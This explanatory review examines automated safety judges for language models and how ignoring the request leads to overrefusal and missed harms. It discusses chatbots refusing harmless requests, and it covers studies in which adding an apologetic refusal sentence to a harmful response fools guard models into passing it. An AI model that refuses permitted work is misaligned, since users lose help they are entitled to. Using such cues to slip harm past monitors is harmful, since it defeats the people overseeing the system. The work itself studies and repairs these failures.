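# Context-blind harm judgments as a cause of overrefusal and missed harms

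## Safety judges and what it means to ignore the request

Companies that build chatbots and other products on large language models use automated safety judges to decide whether a text is harmful. A safety judge is itself a model that takes in text and returns a score or a label. Developers use this output to train a language model toward safer answers and to block harmful messages once the model is in use. Both jobs involve far more text than people could check by hand, so a mistake the judge makes regularly can affect many conversations.

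Whether a reply is harmful often depends on what it answers. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a chatbot that replies "I think so". The reply is harmless if the user asked whether it will rain, but it endorses a racist claim if the user just said that everyone of a certain race is violent. A judge that receives only the reply cannot tell these cases apart.

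Other responses sound alarming but are harmless. Suppose a user asks for help getting confidential government records, and the chatbot declines, adding that the deception required would be dangerous and unethical. Nobody learns anything harmful from that answer. Yet in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that an existing judge scored a reply of almost exactly this kind as unsafe, and they attributed the error to keywords.

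Verdicts like these are context-blind judgments, which depend on surface features of the text and too little on the request it answers or the setting. Context-blindness may be one reason chatbots both refuse harmless requests and give harmful answers. How much it could explain depends on what the judges are and how their verdicts are used.

### Four kinds of judge

A reward model takes a request x, also called the prompt, and a response y, and gives the pair a number, r(x, y). It learns from examples in which people preferred one response to another, and a higher number means that those people would be more likely to prefer the response. As *BiasReducer* (2026) describes, developers can use the number to pick the best of several candidate responses or to train the language model itself, which is then called the policy model.

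A cost model scores harmfulness, so a higher score is worse. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced the split between reward and cost because they thought the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness confused annotators who had to give one overall preference. They instead asked annotators for a helpfulness ranking, which trained a reward model, and a separate harmlessness ranking, which trained a cost model, c(x, y). Annotators also marked each response as harmful or harmless, and training pushed the cost above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. They then trained the policy model to maximize reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. A refusal can therefore score well on safety and badly on helpfulness, which is what one would want if the request was dangerous.

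Guard models are classifiers, separate from the policy model, that label requests or responses as harmful, usually so that a service can block or reroute them. Some also label whether a response is a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that a refusal label does not show whether the response is harmful, since one response can contain both harmful material and a refusal cue, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help.

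The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) does this with two open models from OpenAI, using the same instruction template as for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models.

### Where the verdicts go

A judge that supplies a training signal affects users only through what the policy model learns from its scores, while a judge used as a filter directly determines what users see. She et al. write an input guard as a function of the request alone, g(x), and an output guard as a function of the request and the response, g(x, y).

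An input guard takes little compute because it can reject a request before the policy model writes anything, but it has to predict what the policy model would have written. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how inaccurate such predictions can be. They put about 6,000 requests to seven open models and had a language model label each response for whether it complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the requests carried a malicious label from their source datasets, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. The request label matched the response label in 50.46% of cases, about the same as random guessing.

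That figure probably overstates the gap for ordinary dangerous requests. More than four fifths of the malicious labels came from two datasets in which "malicious" means prompt injection, an attempt to override a system's instructions, and many injections ask for nothing harmful in themselves. A second result from Mishra and colleagues is less affected by this problem, because they first trained the guards on their own definition of harm. When four of those guards received only the request, their precision, the share of flagged exchanges that were actually harmful, was 0.46–0.49. Adding the response raised it to 0.58–0.64. The comparison may be a little unfair to request-only filtering, since the guards had learned from requests and responses together.

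Researchers also use safety judges to evaluate models. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used the guard model ShieldGemma both to rank candidate training examples and to grade how safe their trained models were. A blind spot in the guard model could therefore affect the training data and go undetected in the results.

### A judge's error and a model's behaviour

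A false alarm is a harmless request or response that a judge labels harmful. A missed harm is a harmful response that a model gives or a judge passes. Overrefusal means refusing a request that should have been answered, or blocking the answer to it. Researchers have measured overrefusal of harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words since 2023, when the test set XSTest appeared. XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python program.

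A filter's errors directly affect the system's behaviour. If an input guard raises a false alarm, the user gets no answer, even though the policy model might have given a good one. The system as a whole has overrefused, but the policy model played no part in the refusal.

A judge's errors affect the policy model less directly in training. One false alarm changes one score among many thousands, and whether the model learns to refuse depends on how often the error recurs and on which behavior the helpfulness rewards reinforce. Pandit and colleagues say only that inaccurate harm scores "can misguide the policy optimization process", which is about as much as one can infer from studying a judge alone.

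Overrefusal also doesn't prove that a model was trained with a bad safety judge. Kumarage and colleagues trained a small Mistral model to imitate existing safe answers, with no safety judge scoring its outputs during training. Its overrefusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 12.4%, so a model can learn to overrefuse from example answers alone.

What counts as a judge's error is also in some dispute, because datasets apply the harm label to different things. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels the question and answer together, so a dangerous question paired with an answer that neutralises the danger counts as safe. In other datasets, the intent behind the question can also affect the label. Most of the disagreements that *CourtGuard* (2026) examined between its own verdicts and the BeaverTails labels came from this difference or from mismatched lists of harm categories. Annotators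 in the larger BeaverTails release agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label about 82% of the time, so a judge that occasionally departs from the label may be agreeing with a different annotator.

### Two forms of context-blindness

A safety judge can score a response with too little regard to the request. The plainest example is the reply "I think so," whose safety depends on the question. *BingoGuard* (2025) gives another example, a response about consuming coke, which could mean the drink or the drug. To collect such examples, Sun and colleagues had annotators judge each reply alone, kept the ones that seemed safe, and then had annotators judge those again alongside the preceding message. The resulting dataset has about 11,000 pairs. Existing safety tools did badly on it, including the Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit.

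A swap test checks whether a safety judge ignores the request. The tester has the judge score the same response under two different requests and compares the scores. An unchanged score is evidence of a defect only if the correct verdict differs between the two requests. Often it doesn't differ, because some responses, such as working instructions for a weapon, are dangerous whatever the user asked.

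A judge can also rely too heavily on the request. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compared Llama Guard 3's verdicts on responses with and without access to the request, and found that harmful requests led it to flag responses without careful attention to their content. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard whose makers tried to prevent this by labelling the response alone. For example, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but a response that explains how investigators examine fires may be fine. Labelling the response alone works when the harm lies in the information it contains, but seems a poor fit for a reply like "I think so", where the harm comes entirely from what the reply agrees with.

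The other form of context-blindness is scoring a request by its words instead of its purpose. A judge that reacts to "kill" raises a false alarm when a user asks how to kill a Python program, which only means stopping some software. The same judge may pass a harmful request written in mild vocabulary. This error can happen before any response exists, and it needs a different remedy. Giving a judge the request may help it assess an ambiguous response, but it doesn't help a judge that already has the request and misreads it. The two forms can also combine, when a judge misreads a request because of its vocabulary and then rates the response as more harmful as a result.

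### What a judge gets to see

The request is only the nearest layer of context. Others can change whether a text is harmful, and judges receive them unevenly:

- The request itself. Output guards, reward models and cost models normally receive it together with the response. There have been exceptions in deployed systems: *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes classifiers that evaluate responses in their full conversation, replacing a generation that examined outputs in isolation.
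- The earlier conversation. Several deployed moderation systems now take it in, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). *FlexGuard* (2026) gives its judge the instruction to read a conversation and then decide only whether the assistant's message is unsafe.
- Retrieved documents, which many products fetch and add to the request so that the model can draw on them. She and colleagues describe the normal arrangement as one in which the guard never receives them.
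- The operator's setting, meaning the product and the rules of the business that runs it. A fine-tuned guard mostly has one set of rules built in. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that such guards need new data and retraining whenever the policy or the domain changes.
- The user's stated purpose. A judge receives this if the user has written it into the conversation, but it has no means of checking it. Some designers leave it out of the verdict deliberately: Pandit and colleagues labelled any response with potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user said it was for.

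Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *SaplingGuard* that most guardrails still look only at a request, a response or the pair, which usually leaves out facts about the user, such as age. They built a system for teenagers that also keeps a profile of the user. Adding the profile raised the rate at which the system found the relevant kind of risk from 50.8% to 63.7%. Harmful responses fell from 17.10% to 5.27% with the full system, but that system also rewrites risky requests before the language model receives them, so the profile can explain only part of the drop.

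More context does not reliably improve verdicts. A study by She et al. added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the guards' verdicts before and after. The passages should have made no difference, but input guards changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Output guards changed theirs in 8.4% of cases, and 64% of the 150 changes that the researchers checked by hand were for the worse.

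### Receiving the request without weighing it

Even when the request is part of the input, it may have little effect on the judgment. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public reward model on pairs of responses from two datasets used in its training. For each pair, they calculated the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, then recalculated it after replacing the request with others drawn at random from the same data. The gap stayed centred near its original value, although it should have changed considerably if it reflected how well each response answered its request.

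They describe this by splitting the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The first part of the reward, r₁, depends on the request and the response together. The second, r₂, is called the prompt-free reward and is the same whatever the request was. A judge is fully blind to the request when r₁ never varies, and partly blind when r₂ outweighs r₁. Some prompt-free reward is reasonable. Clear writing is better than muddled writing for almost any request, and for a safety judge, some material is dangerous whatever the request. Prompt-free reward becomes a problem when it decides cases that should depend on the request.

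This experiment shows that giving a judge the request does not guarantee that the request will affect the verdict. Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the standard training objective, which a model can satisfy by learning which response in each pair people preferred, without learning how that preference depended on the request. The reward model in the experiment scored general preference, so the result does not show that cost models or guards have this fault to the same degree.

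## Why one defect can produce both errors

A safety judge that ignores the request can produce both overrefusal and missed harms. It has to treat different conversations alike, so it can be too strict in some and too lenient in others. Fixing one error therefore doesn't have to make the other worse.

### What a judge can learn from the response alone

Let h(x, y) equal 1 if response y is harmful as an answer to request x, and 0 if it is harmless. A judge that receives only y must give the same score whatever x was. The most accurate score available to it is an average over the requests that y might be answering, with common requests counting for more:

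s(y) = E[h(X, y) | Y = y]

The score s(y) is the share of occasions on which the reply y does harm. Suppose 3% of the messages that get the reply "I think so" are bigoted claims, and the rest are about harmless topics such as the weather. The best request-blind score for "I think so" is then 0.03 in every exchange, bigoted or harmless. A service can either block the reply every time, which is wrong in 97% of cases, or allow it every time, which lets through the harmful 3%. More training data would give a better estimate of the 3% but wouldn't show which exchanges are harmful.

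The average also changes with the mix of requests. A judge trained mostly on hostile conversations would learn a high average for ambiguous replies and would wrongly flag many replies to ordinary users. One trained mostly on friendly conversations would learn a low average and miss harmful replies to hostile users.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

This example uses invented numbers. A service handles 1,000 request-response pairs, of which 100 are harmful. Alarming words appear in 300 of the pairs, and 60 of those are harmful. The other 700 have plain wording, and 40 of those are harmful.

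A judge that flags every pair with alarming words catches 60 of the 100 harmful pairs and misses the 40 with plain wording. It also flags 240 harmless pairs that use the same vocabulary, which is 27% of all harmless pairs. It makes both errors because alarming words and harm only partly coincide, not because anyone set it to be strict or lenient.

A judge that considers the request might catch 90% of harmful pairs (its sensitivity) and pass 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). It would then miss 10 of 100 harmful pairs and wrongly flag 45 of 900 harmless ones.

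| Judge | False alarms among 900 harmless pairs | Missed harms among 100 harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Flags alarming words | 240 | 40 |
| Flags everything | 900 | 0 |
| Weighs the request | 45 | 10 |

The 90% and 95% figures are assumed, so the example can't show that reading the request makes a judge this accurate. Some of the improvement might come from reading the response more carefully. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes a response filter that flagged an answer explaining that there is no scientific basis for calling one religious or ethnic group less intelligent than another. Human annotators had marked the answer safe in every harm category. A judge could have seen that the answer rebuts a stereotype without reading the request.

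Harm may also be rarer than one pair in ten. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, 3.66% of the pairs were harmful. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the better judge would catch about 33 harms and raise about 48 false alarms per 1,000 pairs, so most of its flags would be wrong.

### Moving the threshold and adding information

Most judges produce a score, and the system flags texts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. In the example, the word-based judge can assign only two sensible scores, 20% for pairs with alarming words (60 of 300) and 5.7% for the rest (40 of 700). No setting brings it close to both 10 missed harms and 45 false alarms. To miss only 10 harms, it would have to flag all the alarming pairs and three quarters of the plain ones, picked at random, which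 would raise 735 false alarms. To raise only 45 false alarms, it would have to flag fewer than a fifth of the alarming pairs and would miss about 89 harms.

The best setting for the word-based judge depends on the ratio k, which is how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. If k is below 4, flagging nothing does the least damage, because flagging alarming words would catch 60 harms but raise 240 false alarms. Flagging alarming words is best for k between 4 and 16.5, and flagging everything is best above 16.5. The judge that weighs the request beats all three policies for any k from 0.5 to 85.5. Above 85.5, its 10 missed harms do so much damage that flagging everything is better than using this judge at this threshold.

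Better information can reduce both errors because it separates cases that previously got the same score. A judge that used information perfectly would never do worse with more of it, since it could ignore whatever didn't help. Real judges make mistakes with added information, which is why the harmless Wikipedia passages in the study by She and colleagues could make verdicts worse.

In Mishra and colleagues' results, both errors fell when their four guards, which had trained on complete pairs, were given the response as well as the request. Precision improved, and recall, the share of harmful pairs that the guards caught, rose from 0.59–0.67 to 0.72–0.76. Their guards had been missing the response, rather than the request as in the case here.

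*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers a more relevant comparison, because the researchers set both filter systems to refuse 0.1% of requests in a sample of ordinary chats. Testers found serious failures roughly half as often in the system that judged responses together with their requests (0.0089 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.0187). However, the lower figure is based on only two failures, and that system also used a larger model to check responses, which may explain part of the improvement.

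### How pairwise training can succeed without the request

If reading the request is so useful, one would expect training to teach judges to do it. The standard method for reward models doesn't always. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical way to train a reward model. The model turns a difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response:

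P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If y₁ is the response that people did prefer, the training loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

using natural logarithms. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two scores widens in the right direction. The request x appears in the formula, but nothing in the formula requires the gap to depend on it.

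Suppose a developer collects preferences only on dangerous requests, and people prefer the refusal every time. A judge can score every refusal 3 points above every other response without using the request. Its loss on each pair is −log σ(3) = 0.049, down from 0.693 for a judge that scores both responses equally. It would do just as well on new pairs from the same source, but it would also score a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python program.

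Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into quality, which depends on the request, and artifacts, such as length or formatting, which depend only on the responses. They prove that if the two are perfectly correlated in the training data, standard training can't determine whether the artifact itself causes the preference. A reward model can also exploit a weaker correlation. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, the model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that because training minimizes the loss over the whole dataset, a polite tone that is common among preferred responses can gain weight even where it is irrelevant. An apology in a refusal could plausibly gain weight in the same way.

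Now suppose that 20% of the requests are benign, and that people prefer compliance on those. A judge that ignores the request must use one gap, g, in favour of refusal for every pair. Its average loss is

−0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g)

The loss is smallest when σ(g) = 0.8, which gives g = ln 4 = 1.39 and a loss of 0.50. Widening the gap further would lower the loss on the dangerous requests but raise it by more on the benign ones. A judge that used the request could favour refusal by 3 on dangerous requests and compliance by 3 on benign ones, for a loss of 0.049. The benign pairs therefore favour a judge that uses the request. They also show why accuracy can mislead, since a judge that ignores the request picks the preferred response in 80% of pairs but is wrong about every benign request.

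That pressure is weaker in practice, partly because of the order in which a judge learns. The gradient on a pair's score gap is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of zero and 0.047 at a gap of 3. If a judge first learns a shortcut that opens a wide gap, further training on that pair teaches it little about the request. Mao and colleagues call this gradient saturation. They also built a dataset in which adding an instruction to the request reversed the preference, and found that ordinary training still produced a reward model whose score gaps came mostly from the responses. So contrasting pairs may be necessary in some cases but not sufficient.

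The calculation also treats all compliant responses as interchangeable, but real ones aren't. An answer about stopping a Python program reveals what the user asked, so a judge could learn to prefer it to a refusal without reading the request. The loss of 0.50 is a lower bound only if the responses don't reveal the request. Contrasting pairs with ambiguous responses, such as "I think so", are therefore the most effective at teaching a judge to consider the request.

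Changing the loss wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score mathematical solutions for correctness and found that removing the question hardly changed how they ranked the solutions. However, the request usually has some effect on a reward model's scores. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on sets of four responses, each with a request written to make it the preferred one. A judge that ignored the requests would be right in about half of the comparisons, because it would favour the same responses under every request. One strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was right in 70%. The test mostly concerns style, so a model could do better or worse at recognising when a request makes a response harmful.

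Pairwise training also leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any amount that depends only on the request to both scores in a pair leaves the preference probability unchanged, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. So a reward of 2 may be good for one request and poor for another, which is a reason not to use a reward model's raw score as a harm filter with a single threshold. A cost model like the one in Dai and colleagues' work avoids this problem because its separate harm labels fix zero as the boundary.

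Averaging rewards over requests can give absurd results. Mao and colleagues imagine one response that gets a reward of 1,000,000 on 0.1% of requests and 0 on the rest, and another that gets 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second just under 1, although the second gets the higher reward on 99.9% of requests. They therefore average the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and use that to separate the part of a score gap that doesn't depend on the request.

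In principle, a reward model's scores for different requests need not share a scale. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that they could roughly predict a language model's reward on a request from the request alone. They speculate that this may be partly because some responses, such as refusals, got low rewards in training whatever the request. If so, a reward model trained for general usefulness could score refusals low even when the request is dangerous, which would favour harmful compliance. One trained on dangerous requests could score refusals high even when the request is harmless, which would favour overrefusal.

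### From the judge to the policy model

In the usual training setup, which Liu and colleagues write out, the policy model π learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from it. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add to 1.

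If the judge ignores the request, the multiplier for a given response is the same for every request. With β at 1, training with the judge above, which favours refusal by 1.39 points, multiplies the odds of refusing any request by 4. A model that used to refuse 50% of dangerous requests and 2% of benign ones would now refuse 80% and 7.5%. With β at 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 16, and the model would refuse 94% and 25%. The policy model can still tell the two kinds of request apart, because it could do so before training, but the judge pushes it toward refusal on both.

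A judge that reacts to alarming words could also teach the policy model to overrefuse and to phrase harmful content mildly, both through the same penalty. Suppose training gives 1 point for helpfulness to any answer that complies, 0 to a refusal, and a penalty of 3 to any response with alarming words. A compliant answer then scores 1 without alarming words and −2 with them, while a refusal scores 0. These scores are the same for every request. If a student asks a history question that can't be answered without describing violence, the policy model scores highest by refusing. If someone makes a dangerous request that can be answered in mild language, it scores highest by complying.

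This prediction depends on conditions that may not hold. Training can reinforce only responses that the policy model produces. If the model already refuses dangerous requests reliably, it may produce mild-sounding harmful answers too rarely for training to reinforce them. The model may also learn to reword its harmless answers instead of refusing, so overrefusal should be worst where the alarming words are hard to avoid. Training also normally stops well short of the ideal solution.

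An increase in refusals after safety training would not be enough to confirm the prediction. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training on a guard model's score alone made the smallest model refuse nearly everything, but made the others more helpful on benign requests. Overrefusal can also arise without a judge, as it did in Kumarage and colleagues' Mistral model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on toxic requests paired with refusals can spread refusal to harmless requests that the model represents similarly. In a small Qwen model, this tendency appeared early in fine-tuning.

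The prediction about mild phrasing is more distinctive, because merely copying refusals would not be expected to make a model's harmful answers sound milder. A good test would train copies of the same policy model with two judges that differ only in whether they take the request into account, then measure both errors. If the judge is the cause, the copy trained with the request-blind judge should refuse harmless requests more often and also give harmful answers in mild language more often.

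### When the argument fails

Some content is dangerous whoever asks for it. If h(x, y) is the same for every x, the average s(y) is the correct answer, and a judge loses no accuracy by ignoring the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* targets such content. Its training data include harmless responses that use the vocabulary of a dangerous topic but stay at a permitted level of detail, such as a clinical or historical treatment. A guard trained this way may ignore the request and still judge a response by more than its vocabulary. In the 1,000-pair example, such a guard could correct many of the 240 false alarms, as long as the harmless and harmful responses themselves differed.

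A developer may also accept more false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model to block some requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. False alarms within that margin aren't evidence that the filter misunderstood the request. But a strict threshold should leave few missed harms, so a judge with high rates of both errors probably also has a problem with information.

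Even a deliberately strict filter can benefit from finer distinctions between benign and harmful requests. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology filter to describe benign uses in more detail, then retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. The company checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. But it gave no rates of missed harms before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from finer distinctions and how much from a looser boundary.

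Finally, the purpose of a request may not be clear from its text. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same request and receive the same response. Even a judge that read both the request and the response perfectly could report only the share of such exchanges that lead to harm, like the request-blind judge given "I think so". Developers can choose a threshold based on how harmful each error would be, or look for information outside the conversation, such as verified facts about the user.

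## Tests that add refusal wording to harmful text

Training data can reward a judge for relying on refusal cues, but that doesn't prove that real judges do. One way to test this is to add a sentence of refusal to a harmful response and change nothing else. The harmful material is still there, so a judge that changes its verdict to harmless has missed a harm because of the added wording.

### An imbalance in the training data

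Feng and colleagues first counted the labels on responses to harmful requests in two public datasets for training guard models. The training portion of WildGuardMix contains 37,976 request-response pairs, according to *WildGuard* (2024). It includes 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled harmless. The second dataset, GR-Train, has 127,000 examples. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built it in *GuardReasoner* to train guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Of its 19,750 refusals of harmful requests, 114 (0.58%) are labeled harmful.

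Nearly all of these labels are presumably correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But the datasets lack counterexamples in which a response refuses and then supplies the harmful material anyway. This is probably because developers often get harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and harmful responses from models without it.

A guard that checked only for refusals, labeling every refusal harmless and every other response harmful, would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix responses that Feng and colleagues counted, and on 93% of those in GR-Train.

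Test data for reward models can have a similar imbalance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched automatically for surface patterns that predict which response people prefer. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, apologetic refusals predicted the preferred response with a precision of 1.00. A reward model that learned only to favour apologies would do well on those pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward models on this data, so their result doesn't show whether any model relies on this shortcut.

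### What happened when guards saw a refusal cue

Feng and colleagues then tested nine guards from six families on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. They inserted refusal sentences based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, without changing the request or the original response. They did the same with three control sentences without a refusal: a line introducing the answer, a general remark about safety and an unrelated fact. They needed the controls because some guards change a few verdicts after almost any edit.

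Their main measure is the detection failure rate. For N harmful responses and an insertion at position s, it is

DFR(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₚ F(i, p, s)

Here p runs over three refusal sentences, and F is 1 if sentence p turns the guard's verdict on response i from harmful to harmless, and 0 otherwise. So the rate is the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changes a correct verdict into a wrong one. The control rate uses the same formula with the three control sentences. These are the results for insertions at the start of the response:

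| Guard model | Training data | Failure rate, refusal cues | Failure rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
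| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The refusal cues overturned more than half of WildGuard's correct verdicts. Its failure rate understates this because it had caught only 67% of the harmful responses before any insertion, and a response it had already missed can't count as a new failure. By contrast, the two guards trained on Aegis2.0 data failed about 5% of the time, little more than they did with the control sentences. The larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard models had failure rates only about two percentage points higher than with the control sentences.

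These failures are missed harms caused by a surface cue. They don't show that the guards ignored the request, which stayed the same throughout. A guard could take full account of a dangerous request and still give too much weight to a refusal in the response. The guards also didn't need the request to notice most of the harm, because the harmful material was in the text they were judging. Swap tests are a better way to find out whether a judge uses the request.

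The ranking of the guards fits the idea that they learned the shortcut from their training data. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a training set of 17,368 request-response pairs, including 5,200 in which a language model wrote a safe reply to a harmful request. Some of those replies refuse directly, while others offer a different kind of help, explain the danger or redirect the conversation, so a guard trained on them can learn to associate the harmless label with more than refusal wording.

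It is less clear that this variety protected the two guards. The added replies don't supply the missing counterexamples, and adding thousands of safe refusals might strengthen the link between refusing and being harmless. Feng and colleagues published no count of harmful refusals for Aegis2.0. They also didn't retrain a guard on different data to see whether the shortcut disappeared, and the guards they compared differ in both their underlying models and their training sets.

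### Position, size and the meaning of the cue

Guards also failed when the refusal was inserted in the middle or at the end of a response. The seven guards not trained on Aegis2.0 data had an average failure rate on WildGuardTest of 16.39% for insertions at the start, 7.66% in the middle and 12.17% at the end. On 394 harmful responses from the Aegis2.0 test set, the averages were 20.35%, 19.73% and 25.34%, in the same order. The published control rates cover only insertions at the start of WildGuardTest responses, so it is hard to tell how many of the other failures came from the refusal rather than from the disruption of adding a sentence.

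Smaller guards were generally more susceptible. Feng and colleagues tested a small and a large version of each of three guard families. Averaged across both test sets and all three positions, the small version's failure rate was higher by 6.27 points for GuardReasoner, 7.46 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.00 for Qwen3Guard. This is a practical concern because small guards are cheaper to run on every message.

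Adding an apology alone changed 7.12% of WildGuard's verdicts, an apology with an unfinished refusal changed 16.01%, and a complete apologetic refusal changed 37.72%. Adding only the part of the sentence that mentioned the request without refusing it changed none. The guard seems to detect that the sentence expresses a refusal and then give the refusal far too much weight. Removing a list of suspicious words from the training data would probably not solve this problem, because WildGuard was not simply reacting to individual words.

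Misclassifying the altered responses as refusals could explain some of the guards' failures, but not all of them. Feng and colleagues checked this using the five guards that label refusals separately from harm. When a cue changed the harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal in 65.5% of cases for GuardReasoner 1B, but in only 18.6% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

### Switching off the shortcut

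If a guard used the same internal components for the shortcut and for recognising genuine refusals, removing the shortcut would make it worse at recognising them. Feng and colleagues tested this by switching off a small share of the attention heads and neurons in seven guards. They left out the two guards trained on Aegis2.0 data, which relied little on the shortcut.

They froze each guard's weights and learned an on-off setting for every attention head and neuron, which divided the components into two groups. Training pushed one group to reproduce the guard's correct outputs and the other to reproduce the outputs it gave when a refusal cue had fooled it. The quantity they minimized was

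L = 10 · L_correct + L_shortcut + 10 · L_size

The first two terms measure how poorly each group reproduces its target outputs, and the last grows with the share of components in the shortcut group. For most guards, the researchers used 300 cases in which a refusal cue had changed a correct verdict, plus 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliant responses. They then permanently switched off the shortcut group, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the components, depending on the guard.

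After the repair, the average failure rate for insertions at the start of WildGuardTest responses fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The same seven guards had averaged 4.16% with the control sentences before the repair, so refusal cues now changed verdicts about as rarely as neutral text had. Failure rates also fell in conditions that the training examples did not include, from 12.17% to 2.82% for insertions at the end and from 17.00% to 4.00% for insertions at the start of BeaverTails responses.

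The five guards that label refusals still identified 96.89% of genuine refusals after the repair, compared with 98.88% before it. So the shortcut and genuine refusal recognition must depend on partly different components, though the separation is imperfect. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, they eliminated the failures at the start of the response but also cut the guard's detection of ordinary harmful responses from 67% to 30%.

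The combined repair also increased false alarms. On WildGuardTest, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely changed (75.26% to 74.96%), but average recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70%, which implies that precision fell. The published scores imply that the guards wrongly flagged an average of about 52 of the 1,406 harmless responses before the repair and about 81 after it. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the count rose from about 79 to 168. Some of the drop in failures may therefore have come from in effect lowering the guards' threshold for labeling anything harmful.

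### Judges that compare two responses

Developers who use a general-purpose language model as a judge often ask it which of two responses is safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 such judges from five model families. Specialist annotators wrote 576 requests covering five kinds of harm, including misinformation and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of responses from several language models.

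In the tie test, each judge compared a response with a copy of that response that opened with an apologetic refusal. The right answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the altered copy minus the percentage in which it preferred the original, averaged over both orders of presentation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and Claude 3 Haiku 67. Command R scored −49, so when it had a preference, it usually chose the original. The larger Command R Plus scored −2, so it had almost no net preference. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Command R models, so it would be useful for someone outside the company to repeat the comparison.

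The tie test measures how consistently a judge prefers the apology, not how strongly. If two responses are otherwise identical, a very slight preference can decide every comparison and produce a score near 100.

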